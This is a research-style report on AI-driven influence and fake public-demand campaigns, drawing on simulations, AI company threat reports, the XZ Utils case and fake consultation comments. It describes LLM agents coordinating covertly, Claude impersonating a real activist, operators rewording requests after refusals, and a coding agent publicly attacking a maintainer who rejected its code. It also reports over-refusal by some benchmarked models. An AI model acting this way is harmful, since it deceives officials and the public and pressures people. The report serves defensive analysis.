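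| Measure | Common goal | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of operators' comments that went to one another | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| Density of the operators' network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity in meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
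| Overlap in what pairs of accounts reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The result that drew the most attention, shown in the second and third columns, is that giving the agents a list of teammates produced nearly as much coordination as regular strategy sessions did. The agents' stated reasons suggest how this happened. One wanted to repost a message because several teammates had already engaged with it. The agents were using one another's approval as social proof, then presenting it to the audience as independent.

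How far this happened "without direction" is less certain. According to the paper's main text, there were no explicit coordination guidelines, but its appendix describes the prompt for the second condition as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the prompt told the agents to work together, it is unsurprising that they tried, though they still had to work out how. A random number also determined which actions each account took, while the LLM supplied the content, so the experiment is poor evidence that agents can time their posts cleverly.

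The first column suggests that a shared instruction was enough to produce most of the coordination. Operators who didn't know who their teammates were still gave them 82% of their reposts, presumably because those accounts were promoting the same candidate.

These operators were also not very good at seeming independent, as their posts were far more alike in meaning than those of ordinary users. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ordinary users disagreed about politics and had no candidate to promote. But the operators' posts also became slightly more alike as the operators became better organised. Ballon's article describes posts that differ just enough to seem genuine. The measurements fit a group that avoids copying word for word but keeps making the same point, which Orlando and colleagues treat as a sign of a coordinated campaign.

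Better coordination brought more reposts from ordinary users, but comments stayed at about 0.33 per post. It also did not widen the range of users who responded. More than 80% of users who already leaned towards the campaign adopted the hashtag within ten exposures. Opponents took much longer, and users who adopted the hashtag did not necessarily agree with it.

The simulation had only fifty accounts, and three runs per condition are too few to detect small differences reliably. According to Ballon, the team later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and got consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated coordination of this kind is "already technically possible". That is a fair reading if it refers to the operators and not to their effect on people.

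### Simulated changes of mind

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions, which Orlando and colleagues did not, though only those of simulated people. The researchers gave each of 200 LLM "users" a starting opinion and a tendency to change it, taken from a real Reddit user's history. The users then discussed a topic for 50 rounds, with or without 80 additional agents that always argued against the initial majority. Another LLM labelled each post as in favour, against or unclear.

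| Topic | Side the 80 agents took | Users on that side without agents | Users on that side with agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 points |
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 points |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 points |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 points |

The changes are in percentage points, although the paper prints them with a percent sign. The relative changes are larger, with opposition to capitalism growing more than seventeenfold. The agents still never gained a majority. At the end, 76% of users favoured the original side on abortion and 58.8% did on capitalism.

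He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the existing consensus, which they describe as weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures don't obviously fit this explanation, because without any agents, 89.4% of users ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism. Some other property of the topics, or of the text the model generates about them, may explain the differences.

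The effect also depended on how many agents there were and how long they stayed. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents among the 200 users had no detectable effect. A shift first appeared with 40, or one agent for every five users. When the researchers withdrew 80 agents after 10 rounds, opinion mostly returned to where it would have been without them. When they waited until round 30, part of the shift remained.

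Another of the paper's experiments makes these thresholds hard to interpret. The researchers put a single opposing agent among 50 users and varied how many of them could see its posts. The share of users who ended up against abortion rose from 10.4% when nobody could see the posts to 42.9% when everybody could. He and colleagues take this as a sign of how much a platform can amplify one account. But it is strange that one agent could win over about a third of a population, given that a lone opponent had hardly any effect in Asch's experiments. The tasks are very different, but one would want evidence from human subjects before believing that a single stranger could shift people's views on abortion this much.

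### Do simulated users stand in for people?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports that 91.1% of 576 audited simulation studies broke at least one of six rules for valid design. For instance, some researchers gave every agent the same character, and others told the agents to show the bias that the study was meant to discover. Given the instructions from these studies, six leading LLMs correctly identified what the experiment was about in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result. When the auditors reran five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often vanished or reversed.

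The same audit distinguishes between running LLM agents to learn about LLM agents and using them as substitutes for people. The ten operators in the USC simulation belong to the first category. Someone planning a campaign would deploy much the same agents, so the operators' behaviour is fairly direct evidence of how a real campaign's agents would act. The simulation's 40 ordinary users are substitutes for people, as are all 200 users in the study by He and colleagues. A reader can therefore accept that agents coordinate readily and still doubt every figure for how the audience responded.

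He and colleagues did test their simulated users more than many other researchers have. Adding the Reddit histories made the simulated users' changes of opinion more like the real ones. This is some evidence that such users behave realistically among themselves, but it doesn't show that they react to eighty coordinated strangers as people would.

### What investigators have found in real campaigns

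The public record comes largely from AI companies, which can watch an operator prepare a campaign but can see little of it once the posts leave their service. They describe a campaign's audience using the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported on one of the earliest cases, which is still one of the most automated. It was a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*, ran more than 100 social media bots. Its operators used Anthropic's model Claude to write posts and to decide when each bot would comment on, like or share posts from real accounts, according to Candid.Technology. The system kept records of each persona's character and past activity, and bots had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm if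 someone accused them of being bots. Investigators found at least four campaigns that used the network. The operators supplied the campaigns and these rules, while Claude handled the small choices that made each account look like a person with its own habits. The bots interacted with real users, but that does not show that they persuaded anyone.

Later that year, researchers at Vanderbilt University uncovered internal documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson) makes the archive public. According to the documents, GoLaxy harvests social media data and builds profiles of individual users. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the company then approaches those users through adaptable AI personas. If the system works as the company claims, GoLaxy's staff and clients choose the targets and the purpose, and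 the AI decides how to address each person.

The New York Times, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, says GoLaxy "privately claims" it can reshape public opinion, but a company describing its own product has reason to exaggerate. The Vanderbilt researchers go further in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), arguing that GoLaxy is already running such operations. Defense One (2025) reports campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the firm. According to Lawfare, the Hong Kong work concerned the protests of 2020, so it predates ChatGPT and its rivals. It shows that the company had the motive and the customers for influence campaigns, but is weak evidence for what its newest personas can do. The documents are also much better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build than of how many people it reached.

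OpenAI's cases from 2025 show why reach is hard to establish. One network collected 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos and about 10,000 views on a typical tweet. But it had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on its own posts, so OpenAI warned that the likes and views might be fake as well. A second network tried to flood comment sections on Facebook. Most of the comments that OpenAI found had drawn no replies, likes or shares, and the rest had drawn only single-digit numbers.

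### The 2026 threat reports

Large campaigns still need people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a Chinese operation that had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on its own computers. Operators usually combine AI with conventional websites and accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

A smaller Chinese operation came closer to faking stakeholder pressure. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported on accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. The operators were probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments. They chose the subject, the argument and the local news stories, and used ChatGPT to write comments, edit images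 and help with code for managing logins. The posts linked to real reporting about prices, so the deception was mainly about who was complaining.

The same team posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about America's failings. OpenAI had apparently not seen this tactic before. Faking an audience for an influencer may be efficient, since only a few people have to believe in the demand, and they then produce the content themselves.

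Neither this campaign nor a related one about tariffs seems to have attracted much attention. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI placed them in the lowest two categories of the Breakout Scale. It also points out that OpenAI builds data centres and so is not a neutral party. OpenAI's choice of cases therefore deserves scrutiny, but the company did not claim that foreign accounts had created the opposition to data centres.

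Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives the fullest account of how operators divide the work. It covers nine influence cases, seven of which appear below.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people decided | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising a minister over electricity prices | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts that were meant to look spontaneous | Topic, arguments and hashtags | One |
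| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Wrote articles and slanted real ones for different audiences | Target countries and political lines | Two |
| Malaysian election platform linked to a Turkish company | Built tools for managing about 1,000 fake accounts, and rewrote news | Whom to promote or attack, and how many false views to add | Two |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Chatted with people while posing as a real activist | Doctrine and banned words, with a committee approving content | Two |
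| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories in automatic batches | Party line, tone and audience | Three |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Drafted reports, testimony and profiles of politicians | Overall mission, targets and funding of about 300 fake influencers | Three |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Topics and talking points | Four |

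In the Kenyan case, the operator had already decided on the message and wanted Claude to write many natural-sounding posts. The same person also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts reached anyone outside the network of fake accounts and local influencers.

The French network made its sites look independent. They had their own invented journalists and matching X accounts, and more than 250 other accounts commented on their articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. But one day in September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Timing that close can reveal coordination even when the wording varies.

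The Iranian opposition network had more of the swarm's features than any other in the group. Its agents kept long-term memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so they could keep producing material without a person directing each session. Claude once read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitated his style and talked to his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realize they weren't talking to him. But this was the impersonation of one man, and a committee still approved content for the wider network.

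More generally, Anthropic noticed that when every worker's AI draws on the same instructions stored in shared files, the workers don't need to coordinate with or even know of one another. This resembles the USC result, where operators with a common goal behaved much like a team before anyone told them who their teammates were. A campaign can therefore be tightly coordinated yet leave few messages between its members.

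The campaign linked to the Emirates targeted decision-makers. Its operator used Claude to write testimony for two named people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council, and ensured that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Officials would have taken the speakers for independent witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

### Who reached an audience

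How many people these operations reached had little to do with how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions were operations that already had a way to broadcast, where the AI made an existing newsroom more productive. One was the station in the Central African Republic, which aired the material on FM every day.

OpenAI's later reports fit the same pattern. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, ChatGPT wrote posts and comments that sent readers to the institute's site, while copied academic work and profiles of experts made it look authoritative. Most posts got few views, though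 related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

The first operation that OpenAI had put in Category Five came in October. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an invented person through whom Russian operators seem to have controlled a research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for their superiors. They also used it to help with fake leaked documents. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. The centre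 was the most successful front in OpenAI's records, and it looked independent partly because the people in it believed they were.

The Iranian operation in the same report also used seven fake Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles in the press, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Seven fake writers who seem to have reached the same view independently create a small false consensus, and an editor who accepts their work gives it credibility that a new account on X lacks.

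This evidence comes from a skewed sample. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and both companies sometimes shut an operation down before it could find an audience, which keeps the recorded reach low. Operators who run open-weight models (models anyone can download) on their own machines leave no trace in either company's logs. OpenAI has reported that the Chinese strategy it uncovered in February favours such models. AI companies might therefore be least able to see the most automated campaigns, although the posts would still have to appear where other investigators can look.

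### How autonomous are real campaigns?

Most of the known campaigns fall in the middle of the four levels of automation, which run from AI that drafts for a person to AI that chooses its own targets and tactics. The Kenyan operator used AI to write and left the rest to people. The service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 let AI run accounts under instructions, and the Bangladeshi operation could produce stories and queue videos with little supervision. No operator in these campaigns gave agents a goal and left them to choose whom to target and what to say.

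The tools for longer unsupervised work exist. The same Anthropic report describes hackers whose agents searched for weaknesses and stole data from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal human input. Perhaps influence operators supervise their agents more closely because their results are harder to check. An agent can't confirm that it has changed a voter's mind as easily as it can confirm that it has copied a database, and likes are a poor guide when half of them may come from the operation's own accounts. Clients who pay for a particular political message also have reason to want a person checking it.

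Capability may also have been a limit. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises tests in which Anthropic asked its model Mythos Preview to carry out such campaigns from start to finish. The model did better than its predecessors but needed substantial human direction for most steps and was weak at managing networks of personas. The version with full safety training refused both test scenarios from the outset. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the finding about ability may be out of date. Refusals are not a dependable barrier either. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian project, the operator reworded the requests and kept building.

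In one well-known case, an AI agent put pressure on a decision-maker without a clear order from anyone. In February 2026, a coding agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and the project rejected it. The agent then published an attack on the reputation of the volunteer maintainer involved.

People may have influenced what happened even without giving a clear order. Somebody started the agent and gave it the means to publish, and general instructions about how to behave can matter as much as a specific command. Still, the case casts doubt on the idea that manufactured pressure always begins with a human who wants it. The maintainer faced one hostile voice and no invented supporters, so this was not a synthetic consensus. An agent that can open accounts could add supporters with little extra technical work, but in every campaign described above that had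 a false crowd, people had asked for one.

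## Why does such a campaign need no malware or unauthorised access?

The campaigns described so far worked mostly through forms, inboxes and accounts that anyone may use. An operator who wants a regulator to see a thousand angry residents has no need to get into the regulator's computers, because the regulator has invited residents to write in and will probably notice how many do. The argument has four steps:

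1. Comment forms, review pages, public inboxes and social platforms accept messages from strangers, because hearing from strangers is what they are for.
2. Each message in the campaign is of a kind that the channel permits.
3. The institution turns the number of messages into a judgement about what people want.
4. Somebody with the authority to decide acts on that judgement, which is false.

The damage is therefore done by someone who is allowed to make the decision. Even if the emails misled the South Coast board, its members cast valid votes, and the emails in the inbox were unaltered. A security audit of the agency's computers could have found nothing wrong.

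Agencies have good reasons to keep these channels open. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planner Kelly Hickler points out that online comments let officials hear from people with caring responsibilities, shift work or disabilities. Institutions could more easily stop counting comments than close the channels. US federal agencies, for example, should weigh the substance of comments and not treat them as votes. Inflated numbers wouldn't mislead an agency that did so strictly, but a comment from a fake nurse describing a patient who doesn't exist still could. Elected officials can't ignore numbers so easily. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort" to show what people care about, and that AI can remove the effort.

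### How it differs from an intrusion

| | Intrusion | False-consensus campaign |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker targets | Software, a password or a machine | A judgement about what people want |
| What the attacker needs | Access that the owner has not given | The access that everybody has |
| Which defences apply | Patches, access control, malware scanning | Contacting senders, checking identities, giving less weight to counts |
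| What traces remain | Malicious files, strange logins, altered records | Ordinary messages, with clues mainly in the patterns across them |
| Who notices | Security staff or their software | Officials who read the messages, people whose names appear on them, journalists |
| Which law the attacker breaks | Computer-misuse law | Often no computer-misuse law, but perhaps laws on fraud or impersonation |

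A patch corrects software that behaves in a way its makers didn't intend, but a public comment form is working properly when it accepts a comment. Access control keeps out people who aren't allowed to use a system, but anyone may use the form. Malware scanners look for harmful code, and the messages contain none. Spam filters and limits on messages per address can stop crude floods of messages, but they work less well when every message is on topic, has its own wording and comes from a different address.

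A fake letter can be identical to a genuine one, so the recipient can't tell from the message alone whether the named resident exists and meant to send it. Language patterns and metadata (data about each message, such as its time and origin) made South Coast staff suspicious, but they had to contact the supposed senders to find out whether they were real. They contacted about 175 people, and only five replied.

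Such a campaign can also take a long time to discover. The board voted in June 2025, but journalists, advocates and officials did not conclude until spring 2026 that an AI platform might have helped to generate the emails. By then, the effect is harder to reverse than damage to a database, which a company can rebuild from a backup, because a board can't easily work out how it would have voted without the emails.

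Such a campaign is a form of social engineering, the security term for attacks that deceive people instead of machines. Security specialists have dealt with these attacks for decades, but much of their advice is about protecting passwords and payments, and they tell staff to be wary of unexpected requests from strangers. That advice is hard to apply to a public consultation, which consists of requests from strangers.

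### What computer-misuse law covers

Laws against hacking mostly concern unauthorised access. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a number plate for money, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his motive. It observed that the government's broader reading could make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. The year before, a federal court in Washington had reached a similar view in a case about researchers who planned to open fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination.

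So opening a thousand false accounts on a public site is unlikely to count as hacking under the Act, even though it breaches the site's terms. This is less clear if the site has blocked the operator and they find a way back in.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on authorisation, but an English case from 2006 shows that permission to send messages has limits. A teenager had used a mail-bombing program to send his former employer about five million emails. Although the company's server existed to receive emails of that kind, the High Court held that the company's implied consent did not extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. A campaign large enough to bring down a comment site might break the same law, but an operator who wants officials to read the messages would not want to crash it.

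False-consensus campaigns can still be unlawful. An operator who signs letters with real people's names, as firms did in the 2017 net neutrality consultation, may be committing fraud or criminal impersonation. Posting through a hijacked account is unauthorised access, although the victim is the account's owner and not the institution. Running invented personas on Facebook breaks Meta's rules even where no law forbids it. But an operator can deceive an institution about how many people agree without breaking into its systems.

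Stricter identity checks might push some campaigns back towards hacking, since an operator who can't open new accounts has more reason to steal existing ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that attackers can hijack verified accounts too.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists have studied the same problem among machines. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur considered peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. Such a system might store a file on five machines so that one dishonest machine can't destroy it. If all five are really one machine using five names, that machine can still destroy every copy. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities.

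His model is generous to the defenders. Every message arrives, and standard cryptography works. But participants know one another only through messages, so the only direct way for two of them to show that they are distinct is to do something that one alone could not, such as solving two hard computing puzzles before a deadline. The paper proves four limits on what such tests can achieve:

- **Unequal resources.** A test can't demand more than the weakest honest participant can manage. An attacker with *ρ* times that participant's resources can therefore pass it under *ρ* names. If a resident can spare ten minutes and a campaign can spend 1,000 hours, the campaign can pose as 6,000 residents.
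- **Tests at different times.** An attacker who has passed a test can reuse the same resources to pass it again under another name, and there is no limit to how often. A consultation that stays open for two months has this weakness.
- **Vouching.** Suppose a system admits anyone for whom *q* existing members vouch. An attacker with the resources to create *q* false members can then use them to admit as many more as it likes.
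- **Vouching without coordination.** If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different name to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers per newcomer, it gets 100 identities.

These extra identities multiply the attacker's influence. In the last example, a system that could cope with 20% of its identities being false could cope with only 0.2% of its participants being dishonest.

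Douceur concludes that, in any large open system, only a trusted authority that matches each participant to one identity can rule out one party posing as many. Charging for each identity limits the number of false ones, but it limits each party to one identity only if everyone has about the same amount to spend, and a trade association has more than a homeowner.

An authority is also harder to set up than the theorem might suggest. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur doesn't explain how to ensure that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, which can be expensive. The authority must also detect and cancel lost or stolen identities.

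Unlike Douceur's computers, a public body such as a council can compare names with the electoral roll or telephone people. These checks still support his conclusion, because they rely on an authority outside the inbox. He also warns that systems may rely on an authority without noticing it. For instance, an agency that accepts one comment per email address is trusting email companies to stop people from opening fifty addresses, which those companies never promised to do.

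Even an authority that certified identities perfectly could only establish how many people were taking part, not whether forty certified residents were all following one sponsor's script.

### XZ Utils

An operator needs no special access to fake demand, but can use fake demand to gain access. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools found in many versions of the Linux operating system. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from emails and code records.

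In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's contributions. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related project. Collin apologised, said his resources were too limited, and added that Tan might take on a bigger role.

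The messages then became harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens told him "the community desires more" and suggested he hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

The timeline lists only seven messages from the two complainers, over two months. By the end of 2022, Tan could add code to the project directly. In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in it that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux systems without logging in. A second small group then pushed for the new release. A "Hans Jansen" asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt it, and messages from other unknown addresses supported the request. Debian did so two days later. The day after that, the engineer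 Andres Freund reported the backdoor, which had so far reached mainly test versions of Linux.

Writing to the mailing list required only an email address. Planting the backdoor required access that Collin had given Tan, who by then could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). Unauthorised access in the usual sense would have begun only when someone used the backdoor on another person's machine. There was no malware for a scanner to detect until almost two years after the complaints.

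Nobody has proved that Kumar and Ens were invented. The main evidence that they were is that many of these email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, as the journalist Brian Krebs observed. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the accounts are widely believed to be sock puppets, and states that the aim was clearly to force in a second maintainer. Cox thinks the pressure worked, but how much difference it made is hard to judge. Tan had done months of useful work, and Collin really was short of time and had mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest messages arrived, so he might have shared control anyway, only later.

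The complaints date from before ChatGPT, and inventing two people didn't require AI. Most of the effort went into Tan's two years of competent, friendly work. An AI agent that could write good code might keep up identities like Tan's on many projects at once.

### What tests of AI models miss

AI companies test new models for hacking ability, but those tests don't measure this risk. A model that can't exploit software flaws may still write a thousand good letters. A model that refuses to write malware doesn't offer much protection either, because a request for a letter from a worried homeowner to the council looks harmless and usually is. A dishonest operator makes the same request many times, perhaps in separate conversations. *IO Factory* (2026), which describes a system for simulating whole influence campaigns, warns that examining single posts or accounts may not be enough to identify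 campaigns built from AI agents.

Anthropic's results suggest that models handle isolated requests better than long exchanges. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 single prompts about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In simulated conversations that followed the steps of an influence operation, it did so 94% of the time. The two tests used different material, so the gap is only suggestive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more concrete case, in which a user kept rewording a request for a list of invented supporters. The model kept refusing, but in its refusals it described how someone could put such a list together.

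*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests 17 models from eight providers, drawing on over 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the models would help with such an operation at least some of the time. The most resistant models did well partly because they were overcautious and refused harmless requests too. The benchmark is built around claims, so it measures whether a model will write propaganda more than whether it can run a crowd of fake accounts.

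Anthropic has tested more directly how well a model can run a crowd of accounts. The model gets a set of simulated social media platforms and tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting and tracking results. It must run a campaign of several weeks and cope with obstacles such as account bans. One scenario is an astroturfing campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and the other is a campaign to inflame social divisions. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would make it harder to measure ability. The scores below are medians of eight attempts at the hardest level, out of a maximum of 32.

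| Helpful-only model | Reducing turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses that threshold if it can run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing. In an earlier version of the test, Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction.

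Anthropic nevertheless called the September result inconclusive. The test may understate the model's ability, because the model scored close to the maximum, and may overstate its effect on people, because the targets were simulated users played by Claude. The possible overstatement matters less for a comment campaign, where an operator needs officials to count the letters and may not need any single letter to persuade anybody. Because such a campaign may not depend on persuasion, it could be missed by the standard "stress-tests" of persuasion that Schroeder and colleagues want AI companies to run.

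Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the campaign test and handled conversations about influence operations less well than Opus 5 had. The system card for Anthropic's November model also has a section on influence campaigns, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The fully trained version of Mythos 5.1 refused both scenarios. That is reassuring about users who say they want to suppress votes, but someone who asks for one homeowner's letter at a time gives the model no such warning. Both scenarios also target the public, rather than trying to convince a particular official or maintainer that people are demanding something. The test gets harder with more personas and platforms, so the pressure on Collin, which involved two personas on one mailing list, would have been an easy case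 by that standard.

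## Has automation faked public demand in government decisions?

Automation has faked public demand on a very large scale, but the biggest known cases didn't need AI. One was a US consultation in 2017, before language models could write a convincing letter. Another was a British consultation in 2023, in which the false responses contained no writing. There is much less evidence that an LLM wrote the messages in a real campaign aimed at officials.

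### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

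About 8.5 million of the fakes supported repeal. They came from a campaign run through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members included AT&T, Charter and Comcast. The campaign spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. It hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, to attract consumers with gift cards and prize draws and then invite them to sign a comment. Nearly all of these companies made up the consumers' responses instead, according to the investigators' report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021).

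The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud or took a direct part in it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The companies may have thought they were buying real signatures. That is only a partial defence, because a client who pays for signatures in bulk without checking them gives the supplier an incentive to invent them.

The remaining fakes, about 9.3 million, mostly supported keeping the rules. Some 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student used a program that submitted comments under invented names, and it produced almost as many as an industry campaign with a budget of millions.

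The Attorney General obtained $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits from the lead generators, not from the companies that wanted the comments. The sum was slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* names three lead generators, including Fluent and Opt-Intelligence.

The fake comments probably did not change the decision. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, had proposed the repeal before the consultation began, and the commission passed it by three votes to two that December. The fake comments on each side also nearly cancelled out. But the investigators concluded that the industry's comments were meant to give the FCC "cover". Officials can defend an unpopular decision more easily by pointing to millions of supporters, even if they had already made up their minds.

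### Two experiments with language models

The fakes of 2017 were repetitive, which helped investigators to find them. Two experiments then tested whether language models could remove that weakness.

In October 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. A bot submitted 1,001 of them through the official website, and when it stopped, they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments on the docket. Weiss then told the agency, withdrew the fakes, and described the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*. In a separate test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell the bot's comments from human ones.

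The result is worrying partly because the consultation was small. A campaign needs millions of comments to stand out in a dispute over net neutrality, but a thousand were a majority of those submitted on Idaho's Medicaid plan. Weiss withdrew the comments, so the experiment can't show how they would have affected the decision.

In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether officials respond to such messages. In 2020, they sent about 32,000 emails to roughly 7,000 state legislators on subjects such as gun control and taxes. GPT-3 wrote some of the emails and students wrote the others. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points.

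A reply shows that someone in the office thought the sender might be a constituent who deserved an answer, but it doesn't show that the legislator changed their mind. Each legislator also received only a few of the emails, so the experiment tested whether one machine-written letter can pass as genuine, not what happens when an office receives five hundred of them about the same bill.

### The British vaping consultation

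From 12 October to 6 December 2023, the British government consulted on a proposal that nobody born on or after 1 January 2009 should ever be able to buy tobacco legally, and on restrictions on vapes, including disposable ones. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care discarded 90,835 of them as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

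The case attracted little attention until October 2026, when Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of it in the journal *Tobacco Control*. They had used a freedom of information request to find out how the bots answered. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the discarded responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

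Among the valid responses to that question, 79.6% were in favour of restrictions on disposable vapes and 18% were against. The government's response describes people as "strongly in favour" of a ban. If the department had counted every response, including those from bots, 81.3% would have appeared to be against restrictions and about 18% in favour.

About 16,500 false answers would have been enough to turn the genuine majority into a tie, and the bots submitted more than five times as many. The false answers were easy to spot. The department found that the data didn't fit the route a person takes through the online form, and that many responses were duplicates sent at high speed from a small number of internet addresses.

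Maani and Gilmore could not check whether the department had discarded responses from real people. The department refused their first request because of the cost, and their second under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released only the content of the responses and a summary. This matters because a department that wants to ban something could be tempted to classify its opponents as bots. But nearly a fifth of the discarded responses would have to be genuine for opponents to match supporters in number. Such a large error seems unlikely, given how uniform the answers were and how few addresses they came from, though it would be better if outsiders could confirm this.

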